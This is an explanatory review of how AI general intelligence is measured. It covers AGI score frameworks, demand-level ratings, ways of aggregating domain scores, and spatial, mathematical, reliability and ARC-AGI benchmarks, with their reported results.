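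Pass marks also discard information. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system has to exceed 80 percent on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces. A system that scored 95 percent on four of them and 79 percent on the clocks would apparently get zero points, the same as a system that cannot see at all.

### The same tasks for people and systems

Burnell and colleagues propose evaluating a system in three stages. Testers first run the system on a broad set of private tasks, with several tasks in different formats for each faculty. An independent party audits the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

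For science knowledge, the testers would write new questions and give them to the system and to, say, 2,000 adults. If the system outperformed 1,700 of the adults, it would be at the 85th percentile. Burnell and colleagues count knowledge as part of memory, so the testers would then combine this result with the other memory results. They could average the results or fit a statistical model. Burnell and colleagues want them to report the uncertainty, because the tasks may be poor or fail to isolate the faculty, and the same system may answer differently on another try.

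A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each faculty, but not the same half each time. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system matches at least half of the sample, which is true only when each faculty is considered separately. If people's scores follow bell curves and correlate with one another at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is below the median on all ten. Equally few are above it on all ten, so most people would not meet this standard.

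The framework so far contains only profiles of hypothetical systems and no results. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to fill them.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method from Zhou and colleagues, does not need a human sample to produce a score. It has 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for kinds of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which make it harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic.

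Each scale runs from 0, for questions that don't need the ability, to 5 and above. A guide describes every level and gives three example questions. In one well-known story, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally seeing, so Sally looks for it where she left it. A question about where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of these questions and agreed on a level for each. Their levels correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average.

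The next step is to run a model on the questions and plot its success rate against the demand level. For science knowledge, Zhou and colleagues used only the roughly 3,800 questions that were rated no higher on any other scale. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, that level was 4.3.

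The curve has the same form as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *item response theory*, a statistical method for scoring tests, psychologists write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

with θ for ability, b for difficulty and a for the slope. If the ability is 4.3 and the slope is 1, the formula predicts success on 79 percent of level 3 questions, 57 percent of level 4 questions and 33 percent of level 5 questions.

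Ordinary item response theory estimates each question's difficulty from how a group of test-takers did on it, so adding new models to the group can change all the difficulty and ability estimates. Zhou and colleagues take the difficulty from the ratings, so one model's score doesn't depend on the other models, and it depends much less on the mix of questions. For example, Llama answered 62 percent of the science questions correctly. If a tester included every level 5 question 500 times, that figure would drop below 40 percent, but Llama's ability score would still be 4.3. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* notes that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning.

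The scores for different abilities are less separate than they look. A question that demands level 4 science and level 4 logic counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it because of the logic also loses credit for science. This could happen often, because questions in existing benchmarks that demand more of one ability tend to demand more of others. Some scales also have little data. Only about 300 questions went into the scores for understanding other minds, and most benchmarks demand no spatial reasoning.

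### How well do the ratings predict success?

If the ratings capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to make this prediction for each of 15 models. Its only inputs were a question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing wrong. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on questions from tasks included in the training, 0.81 on tasks left out, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out.

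A language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to other tests. Predictions for new benchmarks are still fairly weak, though, and a user with an unusual task needs those most.

Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88 percent in predicting whether models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will answer correctly. This is probably the measure Zhou and colleagues use, not the share of correct predictions, since they give 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. If it is the share of correct predictions, it should be compared with the 71 percent of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, because always predicting success would give that accuracy.

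GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. This is probably not mainly because it supplied the ratings, since it was also the most predictable for the two programs that did not use them.

In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a varied 0.25 percent of the questions on a public leaderboard. They ran models on only those questions and predicted the full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This method reduces the testing needed, but it can't correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

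### Checking that the tests measure the ability

The ratings suggest that many benchmarks measure more than their labels indicate. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its demands are also considerable on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and warn that such weaknesses can misdirect research and policy. Their review includes a checklist for designers.

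A designer can check construct validity by comparing scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that scores on tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The bias benchmark that ranked models in much the same order as reasoning benchmarks fails the discriminant check.

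These problems affect the AGI Score too, because many of its pass marks are results on existing benchmarks. A private test avoids contamination, but it can still measure the wrong ability.

### Which people should a system match?

Morris and colleagues would compare a system with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a representative sample. The same score can give very different percentiles in the two groups. Suppose one adult in five knows calculus, and all of them do better on a calculus test than everyone who doesn't. A system at the median of those who know calculus then outperforms 90 percent of all adults, while a system at the 80th percentile of all adults outperforms only people who don't know calculus.

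Skilled adults are the better comparison for judging whether AI could do a specialist's work. But for attention or memory, it is hard to say who counts as skilled, so a representative sample makes more sense. Such a sample also shows the full range of human performance and how far below the median a weak system is.

The "well-educated adult" that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard is not a sample of people, and the level required changes from test to test. The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in about the top fifth of test-takers. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile of the general population. For listing uses of a pencil, a system only has to match a typical well-educated adult.

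### Tools and workarounds

A history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore turn search off when they test general knowledge and hallucinations, but leave it on for questions about current affairs.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work together and the model alone may behave differently from the product people use. But the result then depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that controls what information the model receives, what it stores and what actions it can take. They compare this problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They want testers to decide which tools to allow for each test and to give the human participants the same ones.

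Hendrycks and colleagues also use the term "capability contortion", meaning a workaround for a missing ability, for looking up facts that a system can't reliably recall, just as they do for rereading a long record of earlier work in place of lasting memory. But "Levels of AGI" focuses on what a system can do, not how it does it, so a successful workaround should arguably count as an ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rereading takes a lot of computation, can overload the system and won't scale to weeks of accumulated work. These are claims about performance, so testers can check them by giving the system more and more to remember. If it still recalled everything after a month of work by keeping good notes, a zero for memory would be hard to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to all added parts, since they suggest that a future memory could be a module that keeps adjusting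 the model. It would help if testers published results with and without tools and described the harness each time.

Passing a test also doesn't show that a system works the way people do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they test for "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", which is more than their tests can establish. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring that a system works like people because it performs like them the "ascription fallacy". They criticise claims about Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. But on one standard decision task, other language models that had only received information about the task came close to Centaur's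 results, so predicting people's choices is weak evidence that a model thinks as they do.

### Is a single total defensible?

GPT-5 scored 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10 on the ten domains, in the order listed earlier. The zero is for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean. One could also take the geometric mean, by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, or use only the lowest score.

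| Method | GPT-5 as scored | With 1 for storage | With 5 for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 57% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 10% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain as well. They weight the domains equally because they don't know which matter most in AI. Reasoning tests predict a person's results on other tests, but the same may not hold for machines.

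The geometric mean, by contrast, is too sensitive to small changes in one ability's score. A single point for storage, which a system could earn by recalling a phone number and similar short sequences after two days, would raise GPT-5's overall score from 0 to 49 percent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

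where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent, based on an earlier total of 58 percent for GPT-5.

Because the formula breaks down at zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of the 16 percent reported in the paper, and a number a thousand times smaller would halve the reported score. The averaged score depends less on this choice and would still be about 22 percent with a true zero.

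The range from −1 to 1 is a choice, however, with little evidence to support it. Fourati points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. But results on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to 58 percent.

The result of any rule that gives extra weight to low scores also depends heavily on how finely the designers divide the list of abilities. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for reasoning, although it failed the small test of adapting to a changed rule. When Fourati combined the parts of reasoning with a weighted geometric mean, the 7 became 1.9. If adaptation were a separate domain, that failure would lower the total score. This is especially worrying when a zero can mean that a system narrowly missed a pass mark.

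Fourati also applied the formula to 17 published benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent. The gap between that score and GPT-5's 24 percent doesn't mean Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead, because none of the 17 benchmarks measures lasting memory. Fourati likewise warns against reading such a score as a fraction of AGI.

Under all these rules, a system scores 100 percent only with full marks in every domain, so the choice of mean doesn't affect whether it counts as an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The choice does affect any estimate of how close a system is to AGI, and a profile is much easier to defend for that purpose. A total is still a reasonable way to track progress over time, as long as the tests and weights stay the same.

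Even total scores are missing for 2026 models. The Hendrycks and colleagues website gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* still relies on the 57 percent scored by GPT-5, a 2025 model. The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled are older than GPT-5, with OpenAI's o1 among the newest. The four-axis index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab includes 2026 models, but it can't supply the missing scores for the ten domains. GPT-5's 57 percent is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

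## What is left to test in language, mathematics and spatial reasoning?

When Hendrycks and colleagues rated GPT-5, they gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only four out of ten for visual processing. It got no points for visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5, but they are still far worse at spatial reasoning than at language and mathematics.

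### Language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *formal competence*, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional competence*, which is the ability to use the language in real situations. English speakers with formal competence know that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable even though "a days" is wrong. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of events in a conversation, and understanding other people.

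Formal and functional competence are separable in people. Patients with aphasia lose language through brain damage but can keep other abilities, and brain imaging shows that certain areas respond when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Formal competence therefore deserves its own entry on a list of abilities, while functional competence mostly consists of abilities already listed under other headings.

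BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Mahowald and colleagues give a human baseline of 89 percent and report that one model reached 86 percent after training on about as much language as a child might hear. A test like this can reveal little about the English of today's far larger models.

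The reading and writing tests in "A Definition of AGI" resemble the ones psychologists give people. A system has to supply the missing letter in "do_r", find the warranty period for a battery in a document, write a paragraph about exercise and correct typos. GPT-4 scored six out of ten, partly because language models receive text in chunks, often of several letters, and so have trouble working with single letters. GPT-5 had overcome this problem.

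There is also less left to test about functional competence in everyday English. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9, but a two-point lead based on nine people is weak evidence that people do better. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every model.

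A BLiMP pair comes close to isolating a language model's knowledge of grammar. Its two sentences contain almost the same words, so knowing more about the topic doesn't help, and the model needs no instructions. Testers can also measure form and use separately with a single sentence. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that recognised "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English but had trouble drawing the obvious inference from it. Those models are now old, but testers can still use the method on newer ones.

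Keeping language out of the other tests is harder, because testers ask models most questions about mathematics or social understanding in words. A psychologist can give a person with aphasia a puzzle without words, but a language model can do very little without text. This matters less for tests in English. If all the models read English almost perfectly, their reading can't explain why one fails a mathematics question that another solves.

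Most of the useful work left on language tests is probably in languages with little written material, which models tend to learn less well. If a model gets a sum wrong in such a language, the tester should ask the same question in English before concluding anything about its arithmetic.

### Mathematics

Calculation means carrying out a known procedure, which a pocket calculator can do. School problem solving also requires finding the procedure. In one sample problem from Hendrycks and colleagues, a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio, begins with the whole numbers a, 720 and b, where a < 720 < b. The task is to find the digit sum of the smallest possible b. Because the ratio is fixed, a × b = 720² = 518,400. The smallest b therefore goes with the largest a below 720 that divides 518,400, which is 675, so b is 768 and the answer is 21. The arithmetic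 is easy once one sees what to calculate. Mathematical research requires proving things that nobody has proved before, and often deciding what is worth proving.

Hendrycks and colleagues test models' mathematics much as schools test people's, giving two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned only four of the ten points, but such exams are too easy for GPT-5 and its successors. Competition problems no longer help much either. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, now classes MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME (an invitational exam for strong American high-school students) as legacy evaluations in its test list, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

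Mathematicians have responded with harder questions. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote questions with a single answer that nobody could guess, such as a number or a polynomial. The organisers accepted only questions that at most three of five current models could solve. Low scores on such a set are partly due to this selection, and they go out of date when better models replace the five. The single-answer format also excludes proofs, which make up most of research mathematics.

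Another problem with very hard questions is that some of their answer keys are wrong. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all of them, and concluded that the published scores substantially understated what models could do. On the corrected versions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 percent of every set when given four attempts per question, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors in equally hard mathematics questions.

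AI has solved problems that defeated generations of mathematicians. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also mentions formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

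Almost no educated adult could do research mathematics. If a benchmark defines mathematical ability by what such an adult can do, GPT-5 had already reached the maximum score in 2025, and even proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't raise it. A proof is also little evidence of how reliably the same system does simpler things, such as counting the mugs in a photograph, because it is one success, perhaps after many failed attempts. It makes sense to keep a short private test of school mathematics for the comparison with people, and to report research separately as a list of what the system has proved and how much help it had.

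### Spatial reasoning

*Mental rotation* is imagining an object turned around. *Perspective taking* is imagining a scene from another position. *Navigation* is keeping track of one's location and finding a route to another place. Hendrycks and colleagues test navigation with questions such as whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. Such questions also require some perspective taking.

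Imagining a chair turning (mental rotation) and imagining walking around it (perspective taking) can produce the same view, but people can be better at one than the other. A 2004 paper by Hegarty and Waller, cited in *AirGroundBench* (2026), reports a dissociation between the two abilities, so a good score on one doesn't replace a test of the other.

Several recent benchmarks include scores for people:

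- Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, use photographs and videos of ordinary scenes. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars.
- City-Cube tests whether a system can relate different views of a scene. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports scores on it for people and for several models.
- SpatialGen-Bench, from *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), lets a system answer in text or by producing a picture.
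- BedBench, from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), consists of computer-generated tasks, most of them about an object built from 10 to 15 blocks.

| Test | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, physical and spatial questions | 94.9% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| City-Cube, all questions | 88.3% | 58.1% (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| City-Cube, perspective taking | 87.4% | 51.9% |
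| SpatialGen-Bench, text answers | 87.8% | 61.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| BedBench, all tasks | 70.0% | 51.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| BedBench, counting the blocks of each colour | 93.3% | 7.2% |

Only the top row includes models close to the best of late 2026, so the other gaps may have narrowed. The human scores also need careful reading. Guo and colleagues kept only the 522 of their 3,466 questions on which reviewers agreed unanimously, so people were bound to do well. The BedBench tasks were not selected this way, and people averaged only 70 percent on them. The best models beat people at judging whether an object fits into a container and whether it has a column above a certain height. These human scores are also rough, because each of 30 volunteers answered one question per task.

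AI systems do poorly at perspective taking in several of these studies. It produced the widest gap on SpatialGen-Bench, where people scored 51 points higher than the best system. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) tested older models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 85 percent of distance comparisons right, but only 32 percent of questions about how a view would change. Navigation has had less attention. Hendrycks and colleagues count it under visual working memory, for which GPT-5 earned one point out of four.

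### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

A system that gives a wrong answer about a picture may have misread the picture or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53 percent to errors in perception and 5 percent to faulty logic. In another 41 percent, the model failed to infer something that the picture implied but did not show, such as what had happened a moment earlier.

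These figures make spatial reasoning look better than it is, because the perception category includes misjudging whether something fits and mistaking overlap in a flat picture for alignment in depth. Many psychologists would call those failures of spatial ability. Looking more closely at a flat picture does little to correct the errors about depth. When Guo and colleagues ran models inside software that let the models inspect the images repeatedly, errors from missed clues fell from 154 to 110, while errors about depth fell only from 102 to 101.

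BedBench separates the causes more directly, by changing the task to see what helps. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, counted the blocks of every colour correctly for only 3 percent of the objects. When the researchers laid out the same blocks as flat tiles, it got 52 percent right, and 90 percent if they treated gold and yellow as one colour. So the model could count and could mostly distinguish colours other than gold and yellow, but it had trouble doing so with a solid object seen from two sides.

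The researchers then trained a small program to read the counts from the model's internal representation of the images, and it succeeded for 65 percent of the objects. Comparing this with the model's own result is a little unfair, because the program was trained on 800 examples and the model was not. But when the researchers trained the language part of the model on the same number of examples and left the image-processing part unchanged, the model reached 69 percent. The internal representation already contained most of the information needed to count the objects, but the model had not been using it.

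Even after this training, the model named the most common colours correctly in only 35 percent of cases when it worked from the images, compared with 74 percent when it was given its own counts as text. Once the blocks of each colour have been counted, finding the most common colour is trivial. The model could do this in words, but it apparently didn't compare counts in this way when it worked from the images.

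A benchmark designer can copy this method by presenting the same spatial problem as a picture, a simplified drawing and a description in words. If a system fails only with the picture, it can reason about the layout but can't extract it from the image. Testers should also remove the pictures altogether, to check that the problems can't be solved without them. GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense dropped from 54 to 7 percent without the pictures, which suggests that the test does depend on them. But on a multiple-choice version of one BedBench task, a model scored 100 percent by always choosing the third option.

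Correct answers can also mislead. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) adapted a children's intelligence test in which the child counts the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones that must be there to support the rest. It also tested parts of the problem separately, such as counting the columns and layers. The strongest models often got the total right but the parts wrong, while people's answers were consistent. A model that gets the number of columns wrong may miscount a stack of a different shape. Under the principle in "Levels of AGI" that only results count, the correct total still earns full credit, but the number of columns is a result too.

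### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to test whether models can answer easy questions every time. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions modelled on embarrassing mistakes that people had posted on social media. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. The benchmark has 544 questions, made up of 136 originals with three close variants each. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 432 of the questions are private.

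The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four attempts was enough, they solved every family of question variants. But when they had to get all the variants in a family right on repeated attempts, they averaged 86 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4 percent. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was 80 points.

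Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31 percent involved misjudging a position, direction or path and 23 percent involved miscounting objects. Many visual errors are to be expected, since 58 percent of the questions include pictures. However, extra reasoning time helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text, which fits BedBench's finding that models go wrong before they start reasoning. Every original question had already caused a model to make a mistake, so the 73 percent describes this collection and not everyday use.

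### The best a system can do, or what it does reliably

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance but not its worst. An average over single tries also hides whether a model fails consistently or at random. Suppose one system always fails the same 3 percent of questions, and another has a 3 percent chance of failing any question. Both score 97 percent on a single try. If each tries every question four times, the first gets all four tries right on 97 percent of questions, and the second does so on 89 percent. Users could learn which questions to avoid with the first system, but they would have to check every answer from the second.

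A benchmark should measure a system's best result over many attempts when answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, so a system that finds a proof on the hundredth attempt has still proved the theorem, and the 99 failures only used computing time. When nobody checks the answers, each failure counts, and small error rates add up. A system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time is more likely than not to make a mistake in a 23-step task, if its errors are independent and it doesn't notice them.

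Benchmarks can also use consistency to rank models that look equal at their best. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran 161 tasks about scientific images three times each. It found that models with similar success rates over three attempts differed in how often they got all three right. Gemini 4 Carbon did so on 103 tasks, the most of any model.

But a benchmark for AGI has to compare systems with people, who also make mistakes. A person who answers 95 percent of easy questions correctly, and makes mistakes at random, would get all four variants right in only about 81 percent of families. So the leading models' score of 86 percent doesn't show that they are less reliable than people. To compare the two, testers would have to score people by the same rule. They could give both people and models new variants, since people would remember their answers to a repeated question.

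For most abilities, the main score should be the average over several variants and attempts, because it is the easiest to compare with human scores. A benchmark should also report the share of tasks a system gets right every time, which matters more than the average to an employer deciding whether to leave the system unsupervised. The best result from many attempts is also worth reporting, but mainly for work such as mathematical proof, where a person or program can identify a successful attempt.

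## Should a benchmark test skills or the ability to acquire them?

A test of grammar, calculus or block counting measures a skill that a system already has when the test begins. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that such skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task, either with enough training data or by building the knowledge in by hand. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers can answer any of those sums correctly, but it can't learn to subtract. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

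Chollet is right that a high score alone can't distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that looks up stored answers. The problem is worse with language models, because their training data are so large that testers rarely know which tasks a model has trained on. But skills acquired through extensive training are still useful. A company that needs a French translator today doesn't care how the translator learned the language, and can't use a quick learner who doesn't know it yet. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

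A general intelligence benchmark needs to test both skills and the ability to acquire them. Skill tests show what a system can do now, and learning tests show how it might cope with jobs nobody prepared it for.

### The terms in Chollet's measure

In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and the measure averages these contributions over a set of tasks.

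- Task scope is the set of tasks. Legg and Hutter used all computable environments, but Chollet lets the tester choose a narrower scope, such as tasks that people can do, and give some tasks more weight than others.
- Skill is how well the system does the task after practice.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out for itself, because neither its starting knowledge nor the practice material contains it. If memorising the practice examples is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.
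- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it started to practise.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system gets from practice. Seeing the same example a second time adds little or nothing.

Suppose two systems both master an unfamiliar board game, so a skill test would give them the same score. The first starts with a tenth of what it needs, gets three tenths from a few practice games and works out the other six tenths. Its contribution is what it works out divided by the rest, or 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second starts with three tenths, gets six tenths from thousands of practice games and works out only one tenth, so its contribution is 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.11.

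Chollet expresses these shares in terms of the lengths of the shortest programs that solve the task, so, like universal intelligence, nobody can compute them exactly. Anything a language model learned in training that helps with the new task counts as a prior. Two models that solve a puzzle equally fast could therefore deserve very different scores if only one had trained on similar puzzles, and outsiders usually can't find out what a model was trained on.

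Chollet proposes tasks that need very little prior knowledge. People seem to be born with, or to develop very early, some understanding of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and goal-directed behavior, which psychologists call *core knowledge*. If a task requires nothing else, a person and a machine start from roughly the same point, or at least the machine gains little from having been trained on encyclopedic text.

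### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet built the first such test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented example, the first pair shows a grey square outline with one red cell inside becoming a square filled with red. The rule might be "fill every outline with red" or "fill each outline with the colour of the cell inside it". The second pair has two outlines in its input grid. The one with a blue cell inside becomes filled with blue, and the empty one stays empty. Only the second rule fits both pairs. If the test grid has three outlines, one with a yellow cell inside, one with a green cell and one empty, the solver should fill the first with yellow and the second with green and leave the third empty.

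Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't reuse an old answer, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5 percent in 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

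ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, some of which a solver has to apply in sequence. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent. By November 2026, the best score in *Results*, ARC Prize's table of model scores, was 95.8 percent.

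Developers may have achieved part of that improvement by training models on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Once the model has practised on millions of puzzles, a hidden test puzzle will probably resemble one of them.

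The foundation believes that this happened with both tests, on purpose or by accident. Its example is Google's Gemini 3, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's number codes for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much seeing them helped.

### Games without instructions

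The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover everything else, including what counts as winning, by trying things.

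The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works. Later levels combine rules the player has already met. The designers also checked whether a single program that played two of the games could be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check is a rough, practical version of the comparison between programs in Chollet's measure.

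In the game cd82, players have to work out that one key turns a bucket, another applies paint, and the bucket's direction decides which side changes. They also have to work out that the picture in the top left corner is the target. A player who connects these facts turns the bucket to the correct side, applies the paint, and repeats this until the result matches the picture.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models of spring 2026 failed at the game cd82. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the effect of the paint key by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for familiar games such as Flood-It, in which the player floods a board with colour.

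### How action efficiency becomes a score

A player could solve many of these games by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions. Ten people played each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system's score on the level is

(human actions / system's actions)².

A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. A cap limits the extra credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A system that matches people on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 67 percent for the game. If it needs twice as many actions as people on those four levels, it scores 17 percent.

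Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A score of 25 percent could come from a system that completes every game but takes twice as many actions as people do, or from one that plays a quarter of the games as well as people and can't finish any level of the rest. Publishing the share of levels completed next to the score would help readers tell these systems apart.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Nobody tested whether one person could complete them all. The human baseline for each level also excludes people who gave up before finishing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, so a system that scores 100 percent is well above the average tester.

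ARC-AGI tests cover only part of Chollet's measure:

| Term | What the tests do | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | use puzzles and games on coloured grids | language, social situations and most other tasks |
| Skill | count the puzzles solved or levels completed | |
| Generalisation difficulty | use new tasks, with private ones that differ from the public ones in ARC-AGI-3 | a numerical estimate for each task |
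| Priors | require only core knowledge | what else a system knows that might help |
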